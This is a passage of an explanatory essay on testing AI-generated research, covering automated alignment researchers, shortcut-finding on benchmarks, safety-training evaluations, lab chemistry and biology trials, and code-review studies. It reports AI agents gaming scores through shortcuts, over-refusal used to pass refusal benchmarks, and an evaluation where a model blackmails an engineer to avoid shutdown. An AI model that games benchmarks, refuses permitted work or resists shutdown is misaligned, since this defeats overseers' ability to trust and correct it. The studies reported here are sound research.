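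The agents never saw the correct labels for the test data, but they could send predictions to a server any number of times and get back the PGR. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The human score of 0.23 came from far fewer attempts.

The researchers then tested two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and programming tasks, where the strong model had to judge whether a solution was correct. They could adjust an idea's settings for the new data but couldn't add or remove parts of the method. According to Anthropic's own summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the winning idea scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score is about half the original 0.97 but still twice the human baseline. Another highly ranked idea scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance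 on code.

That idea relied on the strong model's judgments before training, and those were much less accurate for code than for mathematics. Someone who knew how the method worked could have predicted the failure by checking the strong model's untrained accuracy on the new task, which takes far less work than a full trial.

### Why a shifted test set missed the shortcuts

The agents also found shortcuts on the mathematics and code tasks that raised the score without solving the problem of learning from a weak teacher. Each task had an additional test set meant to differ from the training data, and one might have expected it to expose the shortcuts. The additional mathematics questions came from recent editions of the AIME, an American competition for school students, while the training questions came from a different collection.

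The shortcuts also worked on the test set. For example, the most common answer to a problem was usually the right one, in the new problems as well as the old. The questions were new, but the researchers had built the task around them in the same way, and the shortcuts depended on that construction. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the search on chat preferences, which were harder to exploit, and kept the other two tasks for testing the resulting ideas. They recommend that future studies test ideas on entirely new datasets.

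### What happened in production?

The last step was a trial with Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's training system and a dataset of preferences about helpful answers. The gain on held-out data was 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

Anthropic's summary says the researchers tried the agents' "most effective method" in production, but the technical report describes a trial of a different method, EM posterior, whose PGR on the original chat data was 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 and transferred well to mathematics apparently never had a production trial, so no single method had the drop from 0.97 to nothing that the summary seems to describe.

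EM posterior tries to correct the weak teacher's labels before the strong model trains on them. It works roughly as follows.

1. It asks the untrained strong model which of two answers is better, in several wordings and with the answers in both orders.
2. It estimates how reliable the weak teacher is on each kind of example.
3. It combines the two opinions into a probability that the teacher's label is right.
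4. It trains the strong model on these probabilities, uses the trained model to improve them, and trains again.

Suppose the teacher prefers answer A and is right 70% of the time, while the strong model gives A only a 20% chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8),

or about 37%, so the method now leans toward B. If the strong model has no opinion and gives A a 50% chance, the answer is 70%, and the method just repeats what the teacher said.

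Something like the second case seems to have happened in production. The commercial model's preferences between the two answers were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they caused this by asking the model to reply with only a single letter, A or B. Letting it reason first might have produced stronger preferences. The trial was a single attempt at one idea, with a larger model, new data and a different training system. It shows that the method didn't work straight away in a new setting, but not whether the idea was bad or poorly implemented.

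### Do training recipes survive a change of scale?

Other attempts to move AI-made ideas to larger runs have gone better. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) had agents look for ways to train small language models more efficiently, using ten-minute experiments. They gave the collected ideas to a new search, which could combine and modify them to improve the model's quality, and then trained the result for one hour. Its error in predicting held-out text, measured in bits per byte, was 0.9112, compared with 0.9295 for the original program at almost the same model size. An improvement of about 2% therefore remained in a run six times as long. This result doesn't show how any single idea would have done on its own, because the second search could drop ideas that no longer worked.

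*Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that spent 104 hours turning a raw language model from the Qwen family into a general assistant. On the tests used during development, their model scored 67.3 and the version released by Qwen's developer scored 66.5. On held-out tests, which played no part in the work, the scores were 48.2 and 47.9. The agents' lead shrank from 0.8 points to 0.3, which is better read as a tie, but matching the developer's own model on held-out tests is still a success.

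Some training choices made by AI agents have had the opposite effect in a new setting. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent designed image classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in 10 categories, and then for CIFAR-100, which has 100. Turning off mixup, a common technique that trains a classifier on blends of two pictures, improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.68 percentage points, but turning it on improved accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 0.77. The agent kept its old settings for CIFAR-100 and rechecked them only when a person told it to. The second model was also about four times as large, so it is unclear whether the new data or the larger model caused the reversal.

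In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026), the researchers predicted that designs an agent had found for one kind of data, such as descriptions of molecules, would do worse on another, such as ordinary text. Instead, all 41 of the agent's design changes transferred with a loss of less than 1%. This shows that the changes did almost no harm elsewhere, but not that each one helped.

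### Several benchmarks, one of them hidden

Anthropic's next study of AI researchers, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), built more variety into the search itself. Agents looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models. The behaviors included deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each behavior, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods for up to 48 hours. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

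The agents had three to five benchmarks to improve for each behavior. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where 1 is a perfect score and the baseline is the untrained model's score. A method that raised a benchmark score from 0.4 to 0.7 had closed half the gap. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Two excellent results couldn't make up for a third benchmark on which nothing had changed.

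The agents didn't know that another benchmark existed. The operating system blocked their access to its data, and the server never reported their results on it. The top-ranked method for each of the ten behaviors beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark. The ranking hadn't used the benchmark, so this is a clean held-out test.

For each behavior, the researchers picked whichever leading method did best on the hidden benchmark. That made the hidden benchmark a validation set, so they ran the final test with Petri, an auditing tool whose scores had played no part in choosing the methods. In Petri, one AI model invents situations to provoke the bad behavior and talks to the trained model for one, three or five turns, and a judge then rates the worst thing the trained model did. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every behavior and conversation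 length.

The researchers also applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the methods still improved results on the hidden benchmark. Those tests reused questions that had helped to choose the methods, so the audits of the larger models are stronger evidence. In those audits too, the trained models were at least as safe as the untrained ones.

These tests are still fairly similar to the conditions in which the agents developed their methods. Chen and colleagues chose each hidden benchmark to involve the same mechanism as the visible ones. For deception, they focused on models that lie under pressure and treated lying on instruction as a separate problem. For power-seeking, the hidden benchmark was a set of unseen games from a collection the agents were already using. The audits used new situations but targeted the same mechanisms. A Claude model served as both auditor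 and judge, and the agents that designed the methods were also Claude models, so they may share blind spots.

The training also lowered scores on a test of following instructions, by amounts the study's safeguard couldn't catch. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities, but with 200 questions on the test, only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points would count as clear. Scores fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. No single drop is conclusive, but if rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of ten independent scores all falling would be about 1 in 1,000. Although the cases aren't fully independent, since they share the same questions and some of the same models, the pattern is hard to dismiss.

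The agents' best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven behaviors for which the researchers had proposed ideas. However, the researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not test or revise it, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues point out that this inflates the agents' score.

### What changes when the agents have only one benchmark?

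To test whether the variety of benchmarks mattered, the researchers repeated part of the search with less variety. They gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The full search would have included two other benchmarks for the same behavior. The method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other.

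A larger experiment had the same result. Three teams of eight agents tried to make a model refuse disguised harmful requests, and each team had a different benchmark. Between them, the teams trained and scored 453 methods. The agents' best methods typically closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on their own team's benchmark. Almost none of the improvement carried over to three benchmarks that a team hadn't seen, where its winning method's average score was within 0.03 of the untrained model's.

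One reason is that a model can do well on a single benchmark by taking a shortcut, such as refusing nearly everything on a test of refusing harmful requests. On two of the three benchmarks, the methods that the researchers rejected for too many refusals had closed far more of the gap than those they accepted, for instance 80% compared with 29%. A single shortcut is less likely to work on several benchmarks with different formats and sources. The result agrees with the much smaller effect that Goldie and colleagues found when they gave an agent more tasks to learn from.

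Even with variety, not every further gain on the benchmarks was worth having. For two behaviors, the researchers audited methods from different points in the ranking and scored them from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

| Behavior | Untrained model | Near the bottom | 10th percentile | Near the middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

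Nearly all the improvement in the audit came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. The top methods scored higher on the benchmarks than the middle ones but did little better in the audit. For deception, the method near the bottom had a positive benchmark score but left the model worse than no training would have. Above the middle of the ranking, the benchmarks may have stopped distinguishing better methods from worse ones, or the small models may have been close to the best behavior they could learn in 30 minutes. With only four methods for each behavior, Chen and colleagues can't tell which, and they don't rule out that the gains were continuing slowly.

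In another variation, the agents could train only methods that an AI judge considered surprising. The benchmark scores were as good as before or better. In the audits, the winning method against power-seeking was much safer than the one from the ordinary search, but the winning method against flattery was less safe. The scores available to the agents could not have revealed this difference.

### When the audit becomes the target

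A later trial used the audit itself to choose the training data. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the behavior of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's usual safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data, using a Petri audit of all ten behaviors to score each one. The model trained on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, reached an alignment score of 65%. The released Claude Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

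Coming that close with so few examples is impressive, but 65% is the best score among 50 candidates on the same test used to choose between them, which makes it the same kind of figure as the 0.97 in the April study. The trial has no equivalent of the hidden benchmark or the untouched audit, so it can't show whether the model would behave well in situations unlike those in the audit.

In a week-long search on GLM-4-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the agents also optimized the audit score directly. The highest-scoring model reached 48.0, but a separate check rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best model that passed scored 21.6. The researchers had expected this problem and added the check in advance, but the check would not have caught a side effect that nobody had thought to measure.

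People run into the same problem when they write the training data themselves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from misbehaving in a set of fictional dilemmas, including one where an AI agent can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in very similar dilemmas, and its rate of bad behavior fell from 22% to 15%. When they changed the examples so that the answers discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. With almost three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

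Training this close to the evaluation didn't reduce bad behavior in held-out automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider the approach risky because it removes the warning sign but may not fix the problem.

The researchers then tried training data that looked much less like the evaluation. In these conversations, a user faces a difficult ethical choice and the AI gives advice but takes no action itself. About 3 million tokens of this data improved the evaluation score as much as 85 million tokens of the more similar data, and the resulting model also did better on a broad audit. The data's difference from the evaluation can't fully explain this result, because the quality of the answers also mattered a great deal. The rate of bad behavior was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

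The researchers also added material to the safety training without changing the requests. They included descriptions of software tools the model did not need, along with longer and more varied background instructions. Scores on the fictional dilemmas then improved faster, by a small but statistically significant amount, although the model never acted as an agent in the added material.

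## What do physical experiments reveal about AI-generated hypotheses?

The studies so far tested AI-generated ideas on computers, using data that people had chosen and scoring rules that people had written. In a laboratory, if a chemist mixes two chemicals to test an AI system's hypothesis that they will react, the result depends on the chemicals themselves, including any properties that nobody thought to include in the system's model.

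Models of materials leave out a lot, so chemists may be unable to make a crystal that a model predicts is stable, for instance because its ingredients form some other compound first. Chemists looking for new crystals often start with density functional theory, an approximate way to calculate how electrons behave, to estimate whether a proposed crystal would be stable or break down into other compounds. In 2023, Google DeepMind trained a neural network called GNoME to propose crystals that would pass this kind of calculation. According to Chemistry World's *Robotic chemistry lab joins forces with Google AI*, the share that passed rose from about 10% to 80% as the network learned from its results. *Beyond Structure* (2026), an article on AI and materials synthesis, cites a commentary on more than 50,000 crystals proposed by earlier computer surveys, of which chemists had made about 2%. They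 may never have seriously tried to make many of the others, so 2% isn't a success rate.

Scientific papers also leave out useful information. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers rarely write down which chemicals vary between suppliers or which published recipes need an extra adjustment, and that they seldom publish failed attempts. It cites a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failures chose better conditions for making new crystals than experienced chemists did. A language model trained on published papers has little chance to learn any of this, but an experiment can reveal such problems even if no paper mentions them.

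### The reality gap

Roboticists faced a version of this problem in the 1990s. Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey at the University of Sussex used simulated evolution to design neural networks that steered a small wheeled robot, then loaded them onto the real robot. Their 1995 paper, *Noise and the Reality Gap*, named the loss of performance that can occur at that step. They ran the simulator with no random noise in the robot's sensors and motors, with about the level measured on the real robot, and with twice that level. The networks evolved at the realistic level transferred best. Without noise, evolution could favor networks that needed more precise readings than real sensors give. Too much noise also hurt transfer, because a network can come to depend on noise that the real robot doesn't have.

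In 1996, their colleague Adrian Thompson reported evolving a circuit directly on a reconfigurable chip, without a simulator, using a patch of 100 cells. The circuit had to tell a low tone from a high one, and each candidate's score came from the chip's electrical output. After several thousand generations, the circuit worked almost perfectly, although it had no clock to time the signals. Some cells affected its behavior even though no wire connected them to the output. When Thompson loaded the same design onto a different patch of the same chip, its performance fell by about 7%, and it took another hundred or so generations to recover.

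The circuit had adapted to physical quirks of one piece of silicon, much as the sorting program adapted to three list lengths. A physical test can therefore still be internal. If the search scores its candidates on one chip, one robot or one batch of cells, that object is part of the generating environment, and an external test needs a different one.

### A flaw shared by nearly 384 reactions

On October 2, 2026, Google and the chemistry company Molecule.one asked an AI system to find a new chemical reaction. The system combined Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, with Maria, Molecule.one's platform for planning, running and analyzing chemistry experiments. The researchers suggested some directions, such as looking at promising new reagents, and asked for a "one-pot" method, in which every step takes place in the same container. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical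 reaction* reports that the system produced an idea and a detailed plan within three days. It proposed removing a single nitrogen atom from a molecule to join two common building blocks with a carbon–carbon bond. Many drugs contain the resulting structure.

According to Сизов (2026), *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті*, a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, Maria spent 30 minutes on October 12 planning 384 reactions, each with two different starting compounds, and chemists adjusted the plan. Robots ran the reactions two days later, and Maria's model finished analyzing them six days after that. Some reactions had produced promising intermediate products, but the nitrogen was still there. The chemists tested the products further and found that two ingredients present in nearly all 384 reactions were incompatible. Neither the AI system nor the people who reviewed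 the plan had noticed this beforehand.

Nearly all of the 384 reactions depended on the same two ingredients working together, so as a test of that assumption they were closer to one experiment repeated hundreds of times. They also provided little evidence about the main idea, because a reaction that goes wrong at the start can't show whether a later step would have worked. As the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906, an experiment tests a hypothesis together with all the assumptions needed to set it up, and a failure doesn't show which of them is wrong. In this project, it took chemists with other instruments to find out which one was.

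The plan did include one reaction without the troublesome ingredient, and it worked. After some experiments of their own, the chemists asked the system to plan another series with that ingredient replaced and other conditions varied. This time 37 of 96 reactions succeeded. The series was meant to compare conditions, some of which were bound to be poor, so its success rate isn't that of a finished method. The last set of automated one-pot reactions is closer to a test of the finished method, and six of seven worked. With so few reactions, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to nearly 100%. By November 1, the team had shown that the reaction worked with a wide range of starting compounds, which matters more to a chemist than a high success rate on a single pair.

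The researchers also found that the system had misread some of the papers it cited. A careful reader could in principle have found those errors without a laboratory. But several readers had missed the incompatible ingredients, and the robots exposed the problem within days.

An earlier project allowed a cleaner check on whether a result held under different laboratory conditions. In June 2026, OpenAI and Molecule.one used GPT-5.4 and Maria to improve primary sulfonamide Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction chemists use to attach ring-shaped groups to drug-like molecules. GPT-5.4 suggested that a mild oxidant similar to TEMPO, a stable compound that can take up electrons, would raise the yield and reduce side products. According to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2% over two rounds and 10,080 tiny reactions, and the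 share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%.

Chemists then repeated some of the reactions by hand in larger amounts. With the additive, the yield rose for 11 of 14 pairs of starting compounds and more than doubled for eight. If the additive made no difference, the yield would rise for 11 or more pairs by chance only about 3% of the time. The result therefore didn't depend on the robots or the tiny volumes, although the company that made the claim also organized the repeat. Molecule.one's Piotr Byrski told R&D World that people wrote the prompts, corrected details of the procedures and gave final approval for the experiments.

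### Yeast under stress

A group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built a system that tests biological ideas on brewer's yeast, which biologists have studied for more than a century. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, describe how they combined a language model with formal logic, laboratory robots and mass spectrometry, which measures the chemicals inside cells. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* reports the main steps:

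1. The researchers assembled about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast, such as how it behaves when a particular gene is missing.
2. A logic program searched these facts for patterns and produced 735 explicit rules.
3. The system combined the rules with measurements of yeast chemistry to produce 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids.
4. A language model designed experiments that the laboratory could carry out and translated them into instructions for the machines.

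The researchers then chose hypotheses about five of the amino acids. The robots added each amino acid to yeast stressed by another chemical and measured how well the yeast grew.

Some of the results were interactions, in which two substances together have an effect that their separate effects don't predict. Detecting an interaction requires controls. Suppose caffeine alone cuts growth to 60% of normal, and the amino acid arginine alone cuts it to 90%. If the two act independently, by one common definition, the combination should give 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. If growth is only 40%, they reinforce each other. Without cultures that received only arginine, nobody could tell how much of the extra damage arginine would have done on its own. In the real experiment, caffeine alone reduced growth substantially, and adding arginine reduced it by more than the separate effects would predict.

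Other predictions failed. For example, arginine did not rescue yeast from lithium. Glutamate made yeast more sensitive to a compound called spermine. The system had predicted that the added glutamate would build up inside the cells, but the mass spectrometer showed that it had not. A researcher who measured only growth would have seen the effect and might have accepted the wrong explanation.

In the most useful failure, the system predicted that glutamate would protect yeast against formic acid, but the results didn't support the proposed mechanism. A statistical model then searched the new chemical measurements for substances that might better explain resistance, and ranked aminoadipate, which yeast makes while producing lysine, as a good candidate. The measurements used to pick aminoadipate couldn't also confirm the choice, so the robots ran a new experiment combining it with formic acid.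 Growth improved by about 7% for each extra millimolar (a unit of concentration) of aminoadipate. Brunnsåker and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration of the protective effect.

The system stored its failures along with its successes, which sometimes made a new experiment unnecessary. When it proposed that the amino acid proline would help yeast resist formic acid, the database already held relevant measurements because the researchers had earlier used proline as a control. Those measurements contradicted the idea, so the system gave it a lower priority.

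These successes are weak evidence about the other hypotheses among the 1,933. If the researchers had drawn 20 at random and 10 had held up, they could have said with 95% confidence that between about 27% and 73% of the whole list was right. But people chose which amino acids to test, and may have chosen the more promising or more convenient ones. The hypotheses were also fairly simple claims about one added chemical and one kind of stress, so a success rate for them wouldn't apply to harder biological questions.

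### How much does a confirmation prove?

By Mayo's standard of a severe test, a successful experiment is impressive only if it would probably have failed had the hypothesis been wrong. In terms of odds,

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if true) / P(result if false).

Suppose an AI system proposes existing drugs for a type of cancer, and 80% of the drugs that would help patients kill cancer cells in a dish, but so do 20% of the drugs that wouldn't. Passing this test multiplies the odds that a drug would help by four. If very few of the proposed drugs would help, though, most of those that pass will still be useless, like most of the survivors among the 1,000 candidates earlier. These numbers are invented, but a real study needs an estimate of how often unhelpful drugs pass, which researchers usually get by testing drugs that the AI system didn't recommend.

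A test of Google's Co-Scientist shows why laboratory results need a comparison group. The system is a group of AI agents that propose hypotheses, criticize them, compare them in a tournament and rewrite the better ones. A 2025 preprint and *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, published in Nature in May 2026, describe it. In the test, the system suggested existing drugs for acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. According to the preprint, experts picked five of the suggested drugs to test, and three inhibited leukemia cells in the laboratory. Earlier laboratory evidence already supported using one of the three, binimetinib, against this cancer. Because experts narrowed down the system's suggestions, the result can't show how much the AI contributed. Without drugs chosen in some other way for comparison, it is also unclear whether three out of five is a high rate.

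A study of liver scarring, led by Gary Peltz at Stanford, compared drug targets proposed by an AI with targets chosen by a human. Co-Scientist proposed three kinds of target, and Peltz chose two from the literature. The team tested drugs for all five on small lumps of lab-grown human liver tissue. Drugs for two of the AI's three targets reduced scarring, and drugs for Peltz's two targets did not. This is the right kind of comparison, but it is tiny. If the two successes had fallen among the five targets at random, both would have been among the AI's three 30% of the time.

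In a third trial, José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist how certain fragments of DNA spread between different species of bacteria, which they had worked out but not yet published. The fragments build their own protein shells but take tails from various viruses that infect bacteria, and the tail determines which bacteria they can enter. After two days, the system's top-ranked hypothesis was the same explanation. The system couldn't have looked up the full answer, but New Scientist reported in March 2025 that much of it was already in print. The team's 2023 paper on these fragments had the phrase "steals bacteriophage tails" in its title. The remaining step was to suggest that the tails could come from viruses of different species, a much shorter step than the first accounts implied.

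FutureHouse, a nonprofit, tested its own system, Robin, on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and proposed drugs that might do so. Human researchers did the laboratory work, and Robin analyzed the data and suggested the next experiments. The best candidate, ripasudil, increased debris uptake by cells in a dish. Doctors in Japan already prescribe it as eye drops for glaucoma, but Ghareeb and colleagues, who built Robin, wrote that nobody had proposed it for dry macular degeneration before.

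Comparing treated cells with cells that received no active drug was a fair way to test whether ripasudil increases uptake, but it can't show that Robin is good at choosing drugs. That would require comparing Robin's choices with drugs picked by experts, by a simpler program or at random from the same class. Ripasudil belongs to a well-studied family of drugs, and once one member of a family works in an assay, another has a better than average chance of working too. Clinical Laboratory International reports a commentary on the Co-Scientist and Robin papers in which Elemento noted that the confirmed hypotheses mostly recombine facts already in the literature, such as the known effects of drugs. Recombining known facts can still be useful, because no scientist can read everything and a treatment can help patients wherever the idea came from. But confirming such a hypothesis is less surprising,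 so it is weaker evidence that the system can predict the results of experiments unlike those already published.

### When the system interprets its own results

Robin also does part of the analysis of its experimental results. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) reports that Robin's analysis agent, Finch, writes and runs the code that processes raw data, including data from flow cytometry, a technique that passes cells through a laser beam one at a time and records the light from each. Finch has to draw boundaries on the resulting plot to decide which cells to count. Moving a boundary can change the size of an effect, so the published number depends on the analyst as well as the measurements.

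A dispute about an automated laboratory showed how serious this can be. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, used AI to plan recipes for new inorganic materials, robots to mix and heat the powders, and more AI to identify what came out. In November 2023, its developers reported in Nature that it had run for 17 days and made 41 of 58 target compounds. (Сизов gives the result as 36 of 57.)

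A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. When X-rays pass through a powdered crystal, they scatter into a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. A-Lab's software compared each measured pattern with patterns calculated for known and predicted crystals, and adjusted a model of the best match until it fitted the measurement. As far as the developers knew, nobody had made the target compounds before, so there were no measured patterns of them to compare with. The software used patterns calculated from the same predicted structures used to choose the targets.

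Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly questioned the results within days. In a 2024 paper in PRX Energy, Leeman, Palgrave, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and colleagues examined the products one at a time and concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. Some of the software's fits to the X-ray data were poor enough that an experienced chemist would have rejected them. A subtler problem with many of the other products was that the predictions assumed each element occupied its own positions in the crystal. In real materials, two similar elements often share the same positions at random, and chemists already knew disordered versions of many of the supposedly new compounds. Ordered and disordered crystals can have X-ray patterns that differ only by some weak extra peaks, so software that considers only ordered structures will report the ordered one as the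 closest match available.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, accepted that a person could analyze the samples better, but maintained that the laboratory had demonstrated what it was meant to. The two sides were partly arguing about different claims, because a robot that makes a known disordered compound from an AI's recipe has done useful chemistry but hasn't made a new material.

The experiments produced real powders, and the X-ray data from them contained evidence that the prediction model had left something out. The model and the software that analyzed the X-ray patterns both assumed perfect order, so this evidence went unnoticed. More runs would have produced more apparent successes. People who hadn't made the predictions found the mistake by reanalyzing the same data, which they could do because the developers had published their X-ray patterns. Bisht and colleagues write more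 generally that a synthesis result "must itself be interpreted before it counts as evidence".

Molecule.one's chemists took this kind of second reading when they examined the products of the failed reactions with other instruments. In the Chalmers experiments, the mass spectrometer partly served this purpose, because its data could contradict an explanation that the growth measurements seemed to support.

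### Predicting a result before anyone can see it

Biologists who predict the shapes of proteins have had a better arrangement since 1994. A protein is a chain of smaller units called amino acids, and the order of the units largely determines how the chain folds. Measuring the folded shape can take months or years. Every two years, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) compares predicted shapes with new measurements:

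1. Laboratories that have just measured a protein's shape, or are about to, give the organizers its sequence and keep the shape private.
2. The organizers publish the sequence, and each research group submits its predictions by a deadline.
3. After the deadline, independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured shape, without knowing which group made which prediction.

The main score, called GDT_TS, is a simple average. After lining up the predicted and measured shapes, the assessors find the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimeter) and calculate

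GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

If those percentages are 60, 80, 90 and 98, the prediction scores 82. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and the organizers consider scores around 90 comparable to laboratory measurements. Few scientists doubted the result, even though it was far better than any before it.

CASP prevents most of the problems in the cases above. The measured shapes come from laboratories that usually have their own reasons for studying those proteins, so the predictors don't choose which hypotheses get tested. Every group receives the same proteins, which provides the comparison that the leukemia trial lacked. A group can submit up to five predictions for a protein, but the main rankings normally use only the one it marked as its best, which removes most of the winner's luck. Different people make the prediction, measure the shape and compare the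 two, so a mistaken assumption in a prediction program is less likely to affect the verdict.

CASP can include only proteins whose shapes researchers have been able to measure, and those may be easier to predict than the rest. The measurements also contain some errors. Even an accurate shape doesn't show what a protein does in a living cell, or whether a drug that binds to it will help anyone.

CASP is hard to copy elsewhere, mainly because it relies on a steady supply of results that others would produce anyway. No other group was about to test aminoadipate on yeast in formic acid, for example. A laboratory can still publicly record its prediction before running the experiment, and Bisht and colleagues propose a central registry for all AI-generated hypotheses. In the Penadés trial, as in CASP, the answer existed but was not public. Testing Co-Scientist on a few hundred such questions, collected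 from many laboratories before they published, would reveal far more about it than that single question did.

### From cells in a dish to patients

Even if an independent laboratory repeated Robin's experiment and found that ripasudil makes cells clear more debris, the drug might not help patients. It would also have to reach the back of the eye at a high enough dose and keep working for years without doing damage, and clearing more debris would have to slow the loss of sight. Cells in a dish can't test most of this, because the dish contains no eye and the experiment ends too soon. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never reach approval, although nearly all of them had good results in cells and animals first.

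Rentosertib has gone further in testing than most drugs found with AI. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. After experiments in cells and animals and a first safety trial in people, doctors in China gave rentosertib or a placebo to 71 patients for 12 weeks. The results appeared in Nature Medicine in 2025.

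The trial's main purpose was to check safety, but it also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. Among those who took 60 milligrams once a day, this volume rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters (95% interval 10.9 to 185.9). In the placebo group, it fell by 20.3 milliliters (95% interval −116.1 to 75.6). The difference is about 119 milliliters, and a rough calculation from the two intervals gives it a 95% range of about −11 to 248, which just includes no effect. Each group had only about 18 patients, and 60 milligrams once a day was the best-performing of three dosing schedules, so the difference may be partly due to luck.

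These results are encouraging and much closer to what patients need than any cell assay result. They do not show whether the benefit lasts longer than 12 weeks, whether it holds in a larger group, or whether patients live longer or feel better. Insilico announced that the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial regulators usually require before approval, received a dose on September 9, 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if the trial goes well.

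## Is success in real use a test that cannot be gamed?

A clinical trial measures how patients fare, which no search over molecules can measure in advance. Real use also catches many failures that automated tests miss in programs, chatbots and finished digital work. These products reach people much sooner than drugs do, so developers often treat real use as the deciding test. But users may like a product for the wrong reasons, and a product can seem to help when people would have done just as well without it.

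### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Open-source software projects have maintainers, who decide which proposed changes to accept, or *merge*, into the shared code. Automated tests check what the code does when it runs. Maintainers also care whether other people can read the code, whether it fits the rest of the project, and whether it comes with its own tests.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compared an agent's test results with its staff's review of the work. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects and passed the human authors' hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of the attempts and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood.

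Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, which is weak evidence of how often passing code is acceptable. If half of all passing attempts were acceptable, four in a row would still be rejected about 6% of the time. The reasons for rejection are more informative. All four lacked adequate tests, three had poor or missing documentation, and three had formatting problems, but only one had a fault in its core functionality. METR roughly guessed that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each one. The original maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task, so the rejected code may still have been a useful start.

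In a larger study, METR (2026) paid four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses software tests to check whether a model has fixed a reported problem. Approval rates were about 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

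Those figures include a correction for how strict the reviewers were. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval gets an adjusted score of 50%. Without this correction, the gap would have been 35 points. The correction is uncertain because the 68% is based on only 47 reviews and has a 95% interval of about 54% to 80%. By a rough calculation from METR's averages, the gap could be anywhere from 15 to 29 points.

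METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what AI can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that tests written to check one particular change may reject a correct solution that works differently. METR looked for such cases in 27 tasks and found one.

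### Turning maintainers' standards into a benchmark

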